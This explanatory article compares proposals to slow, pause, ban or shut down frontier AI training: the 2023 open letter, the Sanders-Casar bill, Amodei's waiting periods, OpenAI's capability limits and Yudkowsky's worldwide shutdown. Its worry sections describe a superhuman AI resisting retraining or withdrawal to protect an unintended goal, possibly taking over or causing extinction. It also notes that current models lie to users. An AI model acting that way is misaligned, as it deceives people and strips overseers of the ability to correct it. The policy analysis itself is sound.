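# Is a pause on frontier AI training enough, or is a full shutdown needed?

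## What is the difference between slowing, pausing, banning and shutting down AI?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed ways to slow or stop the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under a slowdown, companies keep developing frontier models, but rules, tests or waiting periods hold back the pace. Under a pause, they stop training such models for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A pause without an end date is an indefinite pause. A ban is a legal prohibition on building a defined kind of system. A shutdown is a worldwide, enforced and open-ended stop to frontier training, with controls on computer chips and often on research too. "Halt" is the general word for any measure that stops frontier training, however long it lasts.

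Many people who call for a halt fear that AI could end human life or leave people with no say over their future, but they disagree about whether a pause would do much to prevent that. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how companies make AI models, because each kind of halt interferes at a different point in the process.

### How companies make a frontier model

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. A program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, often with images and other data, and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. The whole computation is called a training run and can last for months. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, by rewarding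 useful answers, refusals of dangerous requests, or correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Post-training can considerably improve the model's abilities as well as its behavior. Running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks is called inference.

Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that engineers cannot go in afterwards and give the model a chosen goal by hand. (The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian organisation that favours a worldwide halt.)

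Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains the unit regulators use to measure it, the FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of these operations. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of operations a machine performs each second. A realistic sustained rate for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip roughly 800 years, or 3,000 chips a little over three months.

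Training compute is an appealing target for regulation mostly because of that arithmetic. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a few dozen advanced factories make them. A regulator can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, when the model does not yet exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer a compute limit to a test for dangerous abilities because testers can only look for the failures they have thought of.

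A compute limit is still an indirect measure of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so a limit fixed in FLOP allows more capable models over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed. They concede that nobody has yet settled which tests the panel should use.

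### The worry behind the proposals

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would only match it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Scher and colleagues think this process could lead from AI that can do AI research to superintelligence within months or a few years, so they would stop development before AGI with that ability exists.

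When a present-day AI model misbehaves, its developers can retrain or withdraw it. The worry is that a system more capable than the people who run it, with a goal its developers did not intend, might prevent this because retraining would interfere with that goal. Scher and colleagues hold that such a system could then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom).

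### Five choices that define a halt

A call for a halt is fairly vague until its proponents specify what would stop, where, for how long, what would end the halt and who would enforce it.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat training, post-training and inference as separate targets for restriction, and also discuss chip production and research. A limit on new training leaves all existing models in use. If one of those models is already dangerous, they note, governments would have to restrict its use, and limits on training would be less relevant. A limit on pre-training alone would let companies keep improving old models through post-training. Algorithmic research can also raise capabilities even if the size of training runs stays fixed.

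Some proposals restrict the inputs to AI training instead of the training itself. Barnett and colleagues outline a moratorium on chip production, under which factories would stop making new AI chips but existing chips could stay on. Based on forecasts at the time, they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a freeze would remove most of the compute that later training runs would otherwise use. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI.

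Proposed pauses differ in how long they would last and what would end them. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months. Other proposals last until a condition is met, and some conditions are much harder to meet than others. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas propose a pause that lasts until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. A willing government could meet that condition by hiring staff and writing regulations. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, only if someone can guarantee their safety. That requires a scientific result, which no government can decree, and PauseAI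 accepts that it may never come. In that case, under its proposal, nobody should ever train such systems.

Halts differ in which countries they bind. PauseAI urges individual countries to start a halt immediately but does not expect them to maintain it for long unless others join, so it wants a treaty that all UN members sign.

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide enforcement into three jobs, which they compare to taxation: writing the rules, as a legislature writes a tax code; making people comply, as employers do by withholding tax from wages; and checking afterwards, as auditors do. A voluntary pause among companies may have rules but no one to make the companies comply or to check whether they did.

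The table compares four measures on the five choices. The entry for the statutory ban excludes the pause that Sanders and Casar attach to it.

| Measure | What stops | How long | Where | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs | The calendar | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly |
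| Indefinite pause on the largest runs (PauseAI) | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters (weights) or GPT-4's abilities | No end date | Worldwide, by treaty | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control | An international agency |
| Statutory ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | United States | Only a new law | A federal agency and the courts |
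| Worldwide shutdown (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Possibly decades | Worldwide | A way to build superintelligence safely | A coalition led by the United States and China |

### Why the labels mislead

A measure in the table can be stricter than one below it, even though the order seems to run from mildest to harshest. For example, a company might plan a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general assistant that is better than its current product but well short of superintelligence. The six-month pause would delay the run by up to six months. PauseAI's pause would block it until someone can guarantee that the model is safe, which may never happen. The ban on superintelligence, taken alone, would let the company start immediately. For this company, the indefinite pause is therefore far stricter than the permanent ban.

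A ban on superintelligence can also prohibit projects that a pause would allow, so neither measure fully contains the other. If a small laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with only 10²³ FLOP, a pause defined by compute alone would not cover the project, while the ban would make it a crime.

What a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence, and small changes in wording make a large difference. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, which means the ban covers AGI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, reports that under the bill as introduced, a system must surpass human abilities across most fields, which seems to allow one that only equals people. Both versions add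 a separate test, the ability to disempower humanity.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues report that current models already lie to their users, so the ban could reach products on sale today if a regulator read "deceive" broadly, but might affect nothing for years if the regulator read it narrowly. The sponsors evidently did not want to rely on the ban to stop current development, since they also included a pause. The Standard reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and forbids companies to train, modify or fine-tune them until the new department has its staff and rules.

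"Pause" is the loosest of these words. The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, but they also wanted developers to hold back powerful AI until people could be confident that it would do good and that its dangers were manageable. If that is the condition for restarting, the pause is indefinite. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their scheme a "Compute Pause Button" and describe its purpose as a temporary halt, but it includes production quotas for chips, a global registry of computing hardware and limits built into the chips. A shutdown would need many of the same measures. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, likewise describes the aim as a global treaty "to pause AI development short of superintelligence". In *Pause World*, written in support of PauseAI's campaign, Elmore acknowledges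 that both the treaty and the pause "could be implemented in numerous ways".

The other terms are also used loosely. In late 2025 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the same statement as calling for a "moratorium". While promoting his bill to ban artificial superintelligence in September 2026, Sanders told the Associated Press that it "doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In his announcement of 23 September, he said that easing off the gas pedal was no longer enough and that it was necessary to "hit the brakes" (Tom's Guide,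 *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). A slowdown can also become a halt in practice. OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If the techniques do not improve, the limits presumably stay where they are.

### Enough for what, and compared with what?

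The word "sufficient" is similarly vague, and it causes more of the disagreement than the labels do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter proposing it asked for too little to solve the problem. The two remarks are consistent because the first compares the pause with doing nothing, while the second measures it against the goal of preventing a catastrophe.

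Whether a pause is enough depends on its purpose. Six months might be enough time to write shared safety protocols, as the signatories of the 2023 letter intended, but it might be far too short to solve alignment. Some supporters want a halt to prevent other harms, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI in war and terrorism. A measure that serves those aims well could still do little about a system that people can't correct.

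The answer also depends on whether a pause is compared with current development, a slowdown with safeguards, or a shutdown. The comparison with a shutdown is the hardest. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will to adopt it does not exist. A weaker measure that governments would pass might therefore reduce the danger more than a stronger one they would reject, unless passing the weaker one left them unwilling to go further.

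## Who is asking for which measure?

Campaigners and researchers made the first widely noticed demand for a halt in March 2023. By December 2026, members of Congress had written a halt into a bill, and the heads of two leading AI companies had proposed limits on their own industry. The later demands are more detailed than the first, though several are more modest.

### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted laboratories to begin a public and verifiable six-month pause at once on training systems "more powerful" than GPT-4. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they did not want to stop AI development in general. They also asked for permanent measures, including a regulator for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power,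 and liability for harm that AI causes.

Nobody could have enforced the limit precisely. The letter did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret. A rival laboratory could guess from published test scores whether its next model would be better, but an inspector would have had no figure to check a training run against. A limit stated as a number of operations, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, provides that figure.

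More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused to sign. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year, and it released its first model in November.

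Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a milder measure, in which leading developers could agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI also suggested that an international body inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, but it wanted no licences or audits for models well below that level. The cap would slow development, but OpenAI gave no figure for it and did not explain how to measure capability.

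By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved its target from the next generation of models to superintelligence. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include Bengio, his fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. Both conditions must be met, so public opposition could keep the prohibition in place even if researchers agreed that they could build superintelligence safely. The Statement leaves open who would judge that a consensus exists, which public has to agree, and who would enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

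Employees of AI companies published their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an essay nearly the same title in September. Some employees also backed a ban. Cappelletti quotes two who endorsed the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced that month: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

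### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

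A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would administer both the pause and the ban. The pause would halt training above 10²⁵ operations and, according to The Standard, stop companies from deploying systems of that size that they have built but not released. Systems already on the market could apparently stay, but their owners could not fine-tune them. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year to account for algorithmic progress. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs.

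The pause is the first stage of a licensing system, and it ends once the department has its staff and rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before they begin development and get final approval before they release a system to the public.

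The penalties for breaking the pause or the ban are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that the criminal provisions cover reckless breaches, and that some offenders could face a ten-year exclusion from the AI industry. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. If somebody built a superintelligent system anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. (The bill does not explain in its published summaries how officials would destroy a system that had the ability to disempower humanity.)

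Sanders and Casar treat the pause and the ban as complements. Sanders promises a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI in the same sentence of the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. To apply the ban, an official has to judge what a system can do, and the department responsible for that judgement would not yet exist on the day the bill became law. The pause needs only a count of operations, so it could halt development while the department hires people who can test for capabilities. But once the pause ended, the department could charter a project to build superintelligence if the ban did not forbid it.

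The condition for ending the pause would give a government hostile to regulation a strong reason to set up the regulator quickly. A cabinet department needs a secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so a president who disliked the department and refused to staff it would prolong the pause. A hostile government would also have a reason to write lenient rules.

Casar has particularly emphasized recursive self-improvement. In the press release, he says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he called this target critical. The wording matters because companies already use AI models to write much of their research code. A rule against AI that replaces human researchers would still allow this, but extending it to AI that helps them would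 affect every leading laboratory.

The pause and the ban would bind only people and companies under American law. To reach other countries, the bill would direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence, and would make export controls part of the same policy. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement, but the bill would not make the pause depend on one. Legislators elsewhere have taken up the idea of a ban. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a British parliamentarian who told colleagues that superintelligence developed in the UK would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The firm adds that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

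Both versions of the bill went to committee and had not become law by early December. Even sympathetic groups have hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call he favoured "a more measured approach".

### Amodei's waiting period and thresholds

Amodei wants to slow AI development but does not want to stop it, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan, which he summarizes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with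 China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The second essay, published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation.

Three of the principles concern scrutiny. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society were unacceptable. All frontier companies would have to host embedded evaluators, which Amodei likens to banking supervision.

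The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. When a company finished a model much more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next frontier model. People would use the time to test the model and improve its security. The company could use the model for safety work during the wait, and a government agency could extend the period. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

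If every new generation triggered a 60-day wait, a company could go through at most six generations a year, even if training took no time. With a 90-day wait, the maximum would be four. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26. While training runs last months, a 60-day wait slows a company fairly little, particularly as it can keep using the old model to help develop the next one. The limit would matter far more if AI systems shortened the rest of the process to weeks. Its strength also depends on what counts as "much more capable", because a company could try to avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

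The fifth principle could stop development outright, because regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such capability thresholds to caps on compute, Diario TI reports, and would leave a qualified agency to set them. He proposes no values. If the agency set a safety standard that no company could meet, development would pause indefinitely at that level of capability, but if the standard were easy to meet, development would carry on much as before. Unlike compute limits, capability thresholds also require an agency that wants to block a training run to predict what the model will be able to do before it exists.

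Amodei would apply all this only to frontier companies. He thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, so he wants mandatory rules like those in aviation and medicine. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for damage caused by their negligence, even if they had followed every AI regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also reads the five principles as a minimum, but he considers the standards Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

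Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar was unimpressed and answered that laws are better than blog posts. Even so, he and Amodei would both let a federal agency block a training run, and both would restrict recursive self-improvement. Casar would forbid AI to take over the development of new AI, while Amodei would make a company wait two or three months between steps.

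### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose a limit on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit would rise as safety techniques improve and people's capabilities grow. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. This goes further than the usual worry about alignment, because solving alignment would not remove the limit.

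Their second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have grown more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring they would need at each stage.

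OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity on the text is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might give each correct token a probability of 1/4 and score 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

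Perplexity has advantages as a common measure because it is a single number that changes smoothly, and developers can often forecast it from smaller training runs before they commit to a large one. But it depends on the test text and on how a program divides that text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both and keep the text out of their training data. Post-training can also make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

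Perplexity is especially awkward for a limit defined relative to people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, though they were obviously not superintelligent. A perplexity score can therefore rank models against one another, but regulators would need some other test to measure how far a model exceeds a person.

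OpenAI leaves most of the regulatory questions unanswered. It gives no value for any threshold, and it says society must decide how much smarter than people an AI system may be but proposes no limit. It doesn't say who would measure perplexity, judge whether safeguards are sufficient, or act against a company that goes ahead regardless. It does ask every frontier laboratory to commit to forgoing superintelligence altogether if the alternative is to surrender human control. A company could endorse the whole proposal as it stands without changing its plans for next year. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

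Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed an indefinite pause with exemptions. On paper this is much stricter than what Amodei or OpenAI want, because nobody could train frontier models without an exemption, whereas their schemes let companies proceed until they reach a threshold. How much stricter it would be in practice depends on how easily companies could get exemptions. The pause would work much like the charter system in the Sanders-Casar bill if most applicants got one, and would come close to a shutdown if hardly any did.

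### The Trump administration and the new Congress

Trump rejects all of these measures. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reports. He may have meant AI in general, since he said in the same speech that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He was clearer about the competition with China, which he described as a race that the United States was leading. He said whoever won superintelligence would win that race.

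His administration does accept some voluntary checks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he signed an executive order under which developers can share frontier models with the government before release. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, which the Sanders-Casar bill would introduce through charters and approvals. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and an external auditor. Amodei welcomes the accord as a call for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House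 has agreed with China.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over in January. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος presents Amodei's second essay as a contribution to the legislation they might pass. Cappelletti gave the Sanders-Casar bill long odds in September, when Republicans held both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors have to reintroduce theirs. TechRadar reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December and said he would reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

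The bill's prospects remain poor. Trump can veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of both chambers. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a much smaller request than a ban. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. Before the 2028 presidential election, such rules probably have a better chance than a pause, although they too would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

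### What the public supports

Supporters of every measure short of Trump's position can cite a poll in their favour, because answers depend on the question and three American surveys asked quite different ones.

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American research group, asked voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up; 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. Halting development was not an option, so respondents who wanted only more testing and those who wanted a shutdown would both have chosen "slow down".

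Support was lower in polls about a pause. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov's polls from about the same time put support at 58 to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. If so, the wording changed the result by up to ten percentage points for roughly the same proposal.

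The Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults with its Statement in October 2025. In the survey, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or should never build it. The figure combines two groups who disagree about whether a prohibition should ever end. It corresponds quite closely to the first condition in the Statement, but it is weak evidence of support for pausing the training of current models, since someone can oppose superhuman AI and be content with the next version of a chatbot.

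None of these results shows how many people would accept a pause that lasted for years or that China did not join. The surveys also predate the events of 2026, including the bill, so they cannot show how many Americans support it today.

The table sets the main demands side by side, with the administration's position for comparison.

| Who | What stops | How long | Where | What ends it | Who enforces it |
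|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | The calendar | The laboratories, or governments if they do not act |
| Statement of 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Training and modification of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, and release of new ones | Until the condition is met | United States | A new department has its staff and rules | Federal government |
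| Sanders and Casar, ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | United States, with agreements sought abroad | Only a new law | Federal department and courts |
| Amodei, waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it | United States | The calendar, or the agency | Federal agency |
| Amodei, thresholds | Training or deployment of models whose safety lags behind their capability | Until the condition is met | United States | The company meets the safety standard | Federal agency |
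| OpenAI | Progress beyond each capability threshold | Until the condition is met | All frontier laboratories | Developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Not stated |
| Trump administration | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Companies check themselves, with outside auditors |

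## Why do some say a pause is too little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer in TIME on 29 March 2023. He explained why he had not signed the open letter, even though he thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. The letter discussed AI that competes with people, but Yudkowsky was worried about AI that is smarter than people. He thought building it under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

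He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power allowed for any training run. The cap would fall over time to offset algorithmic progress. He might have made an exception for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters at all.

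In the most notorious passage, on enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the countries inside should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Two days after TIME published the article, he explained that he meant a conventional attack on the data centre, which the allies should carry out even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought a lack of clarity about such intentions had started both world wars.

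He also rejected the charge that he was advocating violence. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose one should be open about the force it may require, but that lawful force is different from a private attack. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so a threat to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, though it is a limited one because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

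### The five premises

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which explains why the drafters want such strict rules. The argument needs at least five premises, though none of these texts numbers them.

1. Nobody can recognise the dangerous level of capability in advance. Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing.
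2. Present methods do not give reliable control over a system smarter than people. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. People could not correct a first failure. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman system to win any conflict as surely as the chess program Stockfish beats a ten-year-old, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.
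4. The missing science needs far longer than months. AI took more than sixty years to reach the abilities it had in 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long, and by "safe" he meant only that it would not kill everyone.
5. One builder anywhere is enough. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafters of the superintelligence treaty cannot accept a similar record, because they consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange.

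The halt has to be open-ended because the science may take decades and nobody can say when it will be ready. It has to be worldwide, and cover armies as well as companies, because one builder is enough to cause disaster. Supporters of a shutdown are willing to use force for the same reason, and because they believe a first failure would be final. If they are right on both points, sanctions imposed after someone has built a superintelligence would come too late.

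Because it is uncertain how capable AI must be to become dangerous, the halt has to begin well short of that level. The treaty would forbid any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence, partly because its drafters fear that someone could build it by accident. If nobody has reliable methods of control, a careful builder is in much the same position as a careless one, which rules out licences for trusted companies.

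Supporters of a short pause can accept much of this. Someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in a year or two can agree with everything except how long it will take, and would want a worldwide, enforced pause with an end date. Someone who thinks a failure would be survivable has much less reason to support force. Someone who wants a pause only to write shared safety protocols need not take a view on superintelligence.

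One can also accept all five premises and support a short pause as a first step. The treaty's drafters advise against smaller first steps because they doubt the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. However, MIRI's technical governance team is working on such steps in case governments prefer them.

The investor Geoff Ralston, in *Stop!* (2026), largely shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but he asks individual researchers to stop working on general superintelligence and self-improving AI. The pause would give people time to work out whether, and under what conditions, they can safely resume. In the meantime, he would let work on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, continue. Yudkowsky had already written that many researchers who fear a catastrophe keep working because they expect others to continue if they quit, so somebody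 outside the industry has to stop everyone at once.

### Do the premises hold up?

Even if nobody can recognise the dangerous level, people know something about where the danger lies. The treaty's drafters would let people own up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring, and they judge that this limit will probably remain safe for some time. They evidently think they can identify a level below the dangerous one.

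The practical disagreement is therefore about the safety margin. The capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose would let companies continue until they get fairly close to the danger, so the thresholds require good tests. Westover (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubts that such tests exist. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he says that there is no mature science of risk assessment and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe.

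Few people claim that present methods would control a superintelligence. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue for regulation rather than a shutdown, but they also call alignment unsolved. The harder question is what an imperfectly controlled system would do. Amodei has argued that the pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI system would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A system with a jumble of motives might make mistakes, or even behave badly, without trying to take over.

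A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects to the word "hidden", since the pessimists have argued for this conclusion at length. Another comment there points out that a system's goals can be complicated while its behaviour is still ruthless. A politician, for example, may care about family, music and justice and still be single-minded about winning an election. Amodei is right that mixed motives make a takeover less certain, but they do not rule one out.

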